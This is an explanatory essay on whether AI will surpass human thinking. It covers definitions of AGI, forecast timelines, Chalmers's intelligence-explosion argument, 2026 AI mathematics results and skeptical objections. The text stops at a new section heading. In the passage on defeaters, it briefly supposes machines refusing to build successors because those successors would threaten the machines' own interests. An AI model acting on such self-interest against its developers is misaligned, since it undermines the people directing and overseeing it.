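# Whether machines will come to outthink humans, and whether the date depends on what people believe

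## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as producing text or playing chess. Machines have long been better than people at some mental work, such as arithmetic. Some researchers expect machines to overtake humans at nearly all thinking within a few years, some expect it decades from now, and some doubt that it will happen at all, or at least that present methods will lead there.

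A second dispute concerns the role of opinion. People who expect machines to overtake humans often add that the outcome does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. This can mean that believing something does not make it true, which is common sense. It can also mean that no change of attitude could stop or delay such machines, which is a large claim about politics and economics. Or it can mean that everyone will recognize the machines when they come, which is a claim about words and evidence.

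A person's position in one dispute does not determine her position in the other. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They further divide the transformationalists into those who treat the change as inevitable and those who treat it only as likely. Someone may put the chance at 90% because she expects companies and governments to keep pursuing the technology, so even a confident forecast can depend on what people will want.

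### Turing, Good and Vinge

Modern discussion of the subject begins with *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He meant imaginable computers rather than the ones then running. Much of the paper is the first systematic reply to objections, including those based on theology, mathematical logic and consciousness, and the complaint of people who simply dislike the prospect of thinking machines.

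A machine that does well in Turing's game has matched a person in conversation. The statistician I. J. Good considered a much more capable machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

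Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge argued that people could not avoid creating superhuman intelligence, and asked whether they could guide events so as to survive it. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

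### Terms for what the machines can do

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. A system might qualify if it could draft a contract, debug a payroll program, plan a clinical trial and learn an unfamiliar card game, each about as well as a capable person, but a chess engine that beats every grandmaster and does nothing else would not. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001.

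Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter for any date:

- The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires human-level performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks".
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take a well-educated adult as the standard and test ten areas of ability, among them reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially weak area.
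- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asks for a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

A system that did the work of excellent accountants, lawyers and engineers but cost fifty times their salaries could meet the standard in the safety report's glossary without meeting the institute's.

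In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. They defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to leave aside tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, surgery would meet the definition even if no hospital bought the machines.

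*Full automation of labor* is the same survey's term for the point at which every occupation, as opposed to every task, is fully automatable. For a truck driver, that includes the driving and everything else the job involves. The researchers' combined forecast reached even odds for HLMI in 2047 and for full automation of labor in 2116, although one would expect the dates to be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart. They suggest that thinking through particular jobs may have shifted people's expectations, or that some respondents may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's wording rules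 that out.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to a public forecasting survey, also uses the initials HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. The previous year's participants gave a median of 2030. That figure and the 2047 one come from different groups answering different questions.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines *superintelligence* as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI might prove theorems as well as a capable mathematician, but a superintelligence would be far better than the best living mathematician, chemist or negotiator at their own work. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea.

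### Terms for the date

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2075. A timeline also needs a stated stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into products, and when it has measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

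A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not or, for a group, the middle answer. The person in the example above has a median of 2036. It is easy to overlook the conditions attached to a median. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A single forecaster with exactly these views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Her overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

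Groups also compute their medians in different ways, which can produce different years from the same answers. The organizers of the public forecasting survey took the median of the respondents' medians. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average crossed 50%.

*Effective compute* is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power of the last one, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth for the main phase of training at more than tenfold a year. It estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of between 100,000 and a million from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that better algorithms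 may account for a factor of 5 to 50 within that.

Many forecasting models use effective compute, which is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it but lists what it leaves out. The same innovation might halve the compute needed to train a small model but reduce it tenfold for a huge one. Some calculations have to run one after another, so more chips do not speed them up. Algorithmic progress may also be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones, a difference that a single number hides.

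### What "independent of opinion" can mean

*Factual independence* is the claim that whether people believe in an event does not by itself determine whether it happens. If no machine in 2040 meets a given definition of AGI, a public that is sure AGI has arrived is mistaken. A public that denies AGI has arrived when a machine does meet the definition is also mistaken.

*Causal independence* is a stronger claim: the event would happen, and at about the same time, even if people's beliefs and wishes were different. In notation:

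P(T | do(B)) = P(T)

Here T is the arrival date, which can be "never", and B is what people believe. P(T) gives the probability of each date as things stand, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression do(B), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets people's beliefs to B without changing anything that beliefs do not affect. The formula holds only if the probability of each arrival date would stay the same whatever people were made to believe, from universal confidence to universal disbelief.

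The "do" is there because observing a belief is different from changing it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and in the same period companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. This rapid progress may well have shortened the forecast, so the two happening together is no evidence that expecting AI sooner brings it sooner. To learn that, one would have to change people's beliefs and see whether the date HLMI arrives changed too.

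People who say that nothing can stop AI may also mean something weaker than the equation. They may grant that a frightened public could delay it by twenty years and claim only that beliefs don't change the probability that it never arrives: P(T = never | do(B)) = P(T = never). Evidence of delay refutes the claim about the date but not this weaker one.

Forecasts do not settle either version. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date assumes that nobody halts the research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the opposite view from Vinge, stating that the trajectory of AI "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments and communities will shape it.

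A bank run shows how factual independence can hold while causal independence fails. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in sound loans, so it owns more than it owes. A false rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Belief alone doesn't make the rumor true, but the people who believe it withdraw their money. Once the cash is gone, the bank has to sell loans quickly, at perhaps 60 cents on the dollar. After $17.5 million of withdrawals, its remaining loans are worth exactly what it still owes. Further withdrawals then make the bank insolvent, although it would have survived if its depositors had trusted it. This effect of a belief on the event it is about is called *reflexivity*. Eclipses are not reflexive, because people's expectations don't affect when they happen.

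The remaining claim is that the arrival of such machines will be evident whatever people call it. This claim fails where there is *dependence on definition*, meaning that whether an event counts as having happened depends partly on what people agree to call by its name. For example, suppose a government takes over a bank on a Friday night and reopens it on Monday under a new name, with every deposit intact. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the bank failed.

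The term AGI has the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines definitions that require human-level performance across tasks and finds their main weakness in the word "human", which may mean an average person or a leading expert. The party that claims success has often chosen the tasks too. The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by asking whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The forecast therefore depends partly on opinion, although the panelists are to judge against a written standard. Usage also changes over time, and Turing expected it to shift within fifty years. A machine that outclassed every expert in every field would leave little room for argument, but people could argue for years over one that beat most people at most things and failed oddly at a few.

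## The case that machines will think better than humans

The case starts with the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and contains some 86 billion neurons. It is made mostly of water, fat and protein, and it can write symphonies and prove theorems, so at least one kind of physical system can think. Unless only living tissue can think, people should in principle be able to build other systems that do.

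In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this thought into a formal argument about *emulation*, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart and liver do. People will become able to emulate this machine, and an emulation would be a human-level AI. So there will be human-level AI unless something keeps people from using this ability.

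Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps, and Chalmers replies to the best-known attempts. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that brains do not work by applying rules to symbols, but machines do not have to either, and the neural networks behind current AI do not. The philosopher John Searle argued that an emulation might behave correctly without understanding anything. Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior alone, so his argument does not depend on whether the machine understands, and a vaccine it designed would protect people either way.

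The remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps produce human behavior and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical. He sees little evidence that it affects behavior in ways engineers could not emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

Chalmers also offers an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker than the one from emulation, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat, but it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. He also considers machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or practice, a possible route.

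Neither argument implies that the task is easy or gives a date. Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one-half.

### Room above the human level

Machines can surpass people only if intelligence above the human level is possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence. Computers also avoid two constraints on human brains, which have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can get from food.

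A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while the clock of a modern AI chip ticks nearly two billion times, roughly ten million times as often. This does not mean a chip thinks ten million times faster, because a neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one tick, and billions of neurons work at once. But even a much smaller speedup would give a machine a large advantage. An emulated mathematician running at 100 times human speed, for example, would do a year of thinking in less than four days.

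Faster signals also allow a larger thinking system. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 120 meters a second, so a signal takes at least a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimeters long. Light in an optical fiber travels about 250 kilometers in that time, so the parts of a warehouse-sized computer can exchange signals sooner than the two ends of a brain can. Such a computer can also draw 100 megawatts, as much power as five million brains, although extra power and hardware help only if someone knows how to turn them into better thinking.

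People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. Some AI models accept a million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) in a single prompt, enough for several long novels. This advantage is incomplete, since GPT-5 was especially weak at long-term memory in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, but computers have always been good at storing information exactly.

Unlike a human mind, a trained model can be copied. Raising and educating a physician takes more than twenty years and produces one physician. A trained model is a file, and if it has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes. A link that carries ten gigabytes a second can copy it in a little over three minutes. Engineers can also edit the model directly. They can change one copy, compare it with the original and discard it if it is worse,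 which nobody can do with a brain.

Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. Speed and copying give machines more thinking of the same quality, whereas size, memory and editing might make their thinking better. The distinction may matter less in practice, because a thousand good engineers with a century can solve problems that one brilliant engineer could not solve in a week.

### From human level to far beyond it

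Chalmers's full argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is, there will be AI far more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).

If all three are true, superintelligence will come before too long, "absent defeaters", which means roughly unless something stops it. Chalmers uses "far more intelligent" to mean at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument is much less specific about dates than most current forecasts.

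The arguments from emulation and evolution support the first premise. For the second, Chalmers relies on the idea of an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents who get better at it do not have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because if a learning algorithm produces a system as intelligent as a person, people can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

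The step from matching skilled humans to surpassing the best can be short, as it was in the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first beat a professional player in October 2015, and by May 2017 it had beaten the top-ranked player in the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses chess and Go to argue that other fields may follow the same pattern. He estimates the gap between the first AI capable of nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and the first AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than four years and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten. He says it might be longer because training data contain plenty of examples of ordinary human work but none of work beyond the human level. AlphaGo could get around this by playing against itself, because the rules of Go determine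 who won, but no such rules exist for judging how well a system writes novels or runs a ministry.

### Machines that design better machines

The third premise relies on an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, as Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

The argument needs more than a series of improvements, because the improvements could get smaller and smaller. It needs what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that intelligence can be put on a scale, and that each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. Now suppose instead that the first improvement is 10%, the next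 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The machines go on improving forever, but they never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point.

Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he offers several replies. Gains in intelligence need to bring proportionate gains in design ability only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Small differences in ability can also have large effects on design. Turing helped to create the computer, for example, while an average person would not have. And even if intelligence levels off, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

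The comparison with Turing is the least convincing of these. It shows that able people make discoveries that others do not, but the argument depends on whether discoveries get harder faster than the discoverers get better. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible, and that Chalmers's defense does not overcome the case against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a great deal from self-improving AI, starts from Good's passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the returns on using intelligence to create more intelligence as an open problem. Reasoning from first principles is unlikely to settle the question, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are more relevant.

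A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose that human-level AIs take two years to design computers twice as fast as the ones they run on. They then move to the new computers and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules that out, so the process has to stop somewhere, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit.

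Much of this dispute is about how far and how fast machines will surpass people. The claim that machines will think better than humans depends only on the first two premises. If returns diminished so sharply that AI stopped 21% above the best human minds, there would be no intelligence explosion, but AI would still have overtaken people.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers uses *defeater* to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motivation. People might lose interest in building intelligent machines, or governments might use laws, money or military force to prevent it. The machines might also decline to build successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they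 judged that successors would threaten their interests.

Chalmers would be wrong if the human level turned out to be a ceiling, or if returns diminished too fast, because the capacity for superintelligence would not exist. But if every government banned advanced AI in 2030 and enforced the ban for a thousand years, superintelligence would not arrive, and this would not refute his argument, because the clause limits it to what happens if nobody prevents superintelligence.

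Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to stop such research, they generally agreed that it would not, because stopping would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. This is a political judgment that the three premises do not support. A person can therefore accept the argument and still reject causal independence, the claim that machines will overtake people at about the same time whatever people believe or want.

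### What AI had done by the end of 2026

Chalmers had to argue mostly from principle in 2010, but in 2026 AI systems solved a series of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Two of these problems illustrate the kind of thinking the solutions required.

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given some number of points on a flat surface. A row of 100 points spaced one unit apart has 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten square grid with the same spacing has 180. Shrinking the grid until points that were five steps apart are one unit apart raises the count to 268. Each point then has partners diagonally as well as along the rows and columns, because a move of three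 steps across and four up covers a distance of exactly five steps (3² + 4² = 5²).

Erdős used larger grids and better-chosen distances to make the number of pairs per point grow without limit, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs among *n* points should eventually stay below *n*^(1+ε). According to a May post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), many papers on the problem had brought little improvement. OpenAI's model showed that there are ever-larger arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then found an explicit exponent of about 1.014, which is only slightly above 1, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

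A refutation needs an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that covers all of them, so drawing more pictures would not have been enough. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people later worked with an AI tool to improve the presentation. In the same paper, mathematicians published a shorter proof that they had verified themselves. The full problem remains open. As Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, the best proven upper limit has an exponent of 4/3, well above 1.014. Senger tried to lower that limit, mostly between 2015 and 2021, and got stuck.

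Mathematicians disagree more about what kind of achievement the result is than about whether it is impressive. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Its tools already existed, although using them on this problem appears to have been new. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought that AI has an advantage because it can try all the known methods and pursue difficult ones for longer without getting overwhelmed. On that account, the model surpassed people more in persistence and breadth than in originality. But much of expert thinking consists of seeing that a known tool fits a problem where nobody has used it.

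Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given size. The formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies a limit on how large such errors can become.

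It does so through the *zeta function*, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers *s*, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at certain values of *s*, called its zeros. Apart from some that are easy to describe, each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½. If so, the error up to a number *x* is never much larger than the square root of *x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. A zero with a real part of ¾ would allow errors a thousand times larger for the same *x*. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so checking could not prove the conjecture.

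On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as number theorists state it and had run the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found no errors. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce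 a version of about 76,000 lines.

The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it well. Experts told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the broad argument in Alpöge's accompanying note made no sense to them. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The result is therefore strong evidence that a mathematician working with AI can do what mathematicians alone could not. The unit distance result is better evidence of what AI can do with little help, although the problem is less famous.

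Other results came from across mathematics. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A September post on Computational Complexity reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. In November OpenAI completed a proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^(9/4) steps, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Doubling *n* multiplies the work by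 8 with the method taught in school and by about 4.8 with the best possible method, for which many researchers had expected a factor of 4.

Medicine tests a different skill, because a physician has to decide what to find out as well as what to conclude. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The second comparison may matter more, since a generalist would refer many of the hardest patients to a specialist. Neither comparison required anyone to examine a real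 patient or notice a symptom that the case file left out.

### How far the record reaches

Machines have now surpassed the best people at several kinds of demanding thought, so there is no general barrier at the human level. Chess programs did this decades ago, though a skeptic could reply that chess has fixed rules and a small board. That objection applies less to research mathematics, because mathematicians don't choose from a list of legal moves that includes the right idea.

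These results do not show that machines will surpass people in every field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program such as Lean can reject a false proof, however persuasive, and a system can keep trying until one passes. The diagnosis study also used cases with known answers. Nobody can quickly check whether a peace treaty will last or a child will do better at another school, so abilities that depend on such judgments may improve more slowly.

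In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument to avoid assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His version distinguishes an ability that improves itself, such as programming, from other abilities that people care about. Those other abilities will grow with the self-improving one only if they are correlated with it, and he considered the strength of that correlation an open question. He also pointed out that the connection can be indirect. A machine that is a superb programmer but a poor negotiator might still build a good negotiator. It would need a way to tell good negotiating from bad, which a proof checker cannot provide.

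## The case that they will not, or not by present methods

Chalmers's argument fails if something about human thought means machines can never match it, and a few philosophers and mathematicians have tried to show that this is so. A larger group of critics makes the more modest claim that the language models companies now build will not outthink humans. Someone who accepts that claim can still expect superhuman machines from a method nobody has invented yet.

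### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that no machine can equal a human mind. Penrose later developed the argument, which is his main reason for thinking the brain does something no computer can.

The theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, is about formal systems, in which a program can check every proof. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F has no proof of G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the opposite of G. F would then have proved both a statement and its opposite, which a consistent system never does. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

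Lucas's argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine matches a certain mathematician, so that a formal system F proves exactly the arithmetic that she can establish.
2. F has a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, so the machine does not match her after all.

The same steps apply to any other machine. To avoid relying on one fallible person, Penrose considered only what mathematicians as a group accept as beyond doubt.

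Most logicians reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F is assumed to describe her own reasoning, she has to know that her reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she cannot prove it either. She may be confident that her reasoning is consistent, but she could be mistaken, as Gottlob Frege was. He spent years building a foundation for arithmetic from principles that he found evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

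Even if the argument were sound, it would also matter less than it seems to. It concerns a machine that never contradicts itself, but both people and AI systems make mistakes. A machine that could not prove its own G might still diagnose patients or prove new theorems better than anyone alive.

### Skill, common sense and complexity

Dreyfus based his objection on everyday competence. Early AI researchers tried to write down human knowledge as rules, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that the attempt would never end. For example, the rule that a driver should brake for an object in the road needs an exception for an empty plastic bag, and that exception needs another for a bag with something heavy in it. Every rule also needs further rules about when it applies. Experienced drivers see what matters in a situation without working through such a list, because they have spent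 years in a body among other people and things.

Later attempts to write down common sense bore him out. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected millions of hand-written facts and rules without getting close to what a child knows.

Neural networks avoid this problem because they learn from examples instead of rules, and what they learn can be as hard to put into words as a driver's feel for the road. Dreyfus was right about the rule-based method he attacked. He and his brother Stuart anticipated this objection in 1988, arguing that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotion, selfhood and desire. But language models have learned a great deal of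 common sense from text without having a body. The brothers' argument is more plausible for physical work, such as nursing or plumbing.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer a more general argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They point out that a computer can only run mathematical models. Mathematics works well for systems such as a satellite in orbit, where a few fixed laws govern a few forces, but badly for what they call complex systems, whose parts and interactions keep changing. Human minds and societies are complex systems, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can model the mind well enough to give a computer human-level intelligence.

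They argue that machine learning does not avoid the problem, because it finds patterns in past data and a complex system does not keep producing the same patterns. For example, a program that learns from old stock prices may do well until other traders notice what it is doing and change their behavior.

Landgrebe and Smith's premises about prediction are plausible, but their conclusion does not follow. A machine can give a better answer than a particular person would without predicting what that person will say. People also get by in complex systems with rough models, as a physician does with the human body, and a machine with somewhat better rough models could outdo them. Builders do not need a theory of what they build, either. Evolution produced brains without one, and AI companies cannot predict what their own networks will write. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never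 master human conversation, in a book that came out a few months before ChatGPT. Chatbots converse imperfectly, but far better than they could if the argument were right.

### A proof about learning from data

The most technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that thinks like a person is possible in principle. But they try to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time.

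They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented, as long as the resulting program A fits into a given amount of memory. The program also has to do only slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

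B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance that a behavior chosen at random is in B_s. Let *n* be the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* increases, but no faster than some fixed power such as 1/n². Suppose there are 100 possible behaviors, people might show five of them, and *n* is 10. Guessing is right 5% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n² the program needs to be right only 6% of the time. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program.

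The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a series of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

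Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labeled inputs several times and test the resulting programs on new inputs. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This test would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if the common belief about hard problems is right, Ingenia has no fast method.

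Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like in loose tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof makes a mistaken assumption about the data. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behavior, but the proof shows only that no fast method works on *every* set of examples that a fast program could generate. Computer scientists have long known that some patterns are too hard to learn.

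Ciphers produce such patterns. Suppose each label is one digit of the output of a good cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but a learner without the key would have to search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about ten billion billion years. Nobody has shown that human behavior in general is scrambled in this way, and much of it has obvious structure, such as chess players making legal moves and speakers mostly following grammar.

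To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. No step of the mathematics changes, so the proof would imply that programs cannot feasibly learn to label those photographs, although programs do learn this. It would also imply that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behavior mathematically and show that it in particular is hard to learn. People can encrypt text by hand, so a few human outputs are unlearnable for anyone who sees neither the key nor the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy does not think such cases make an interesting problem. Nobody has proved that human behavior is feasible to learn, and he does not claim to have done so.

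Even if the repair succeeded, it would apply only to imitation. A superhuman Go program may choose moves that no person would consider, so it could fail Ingenia's test because it plays too well.

### Learning something new

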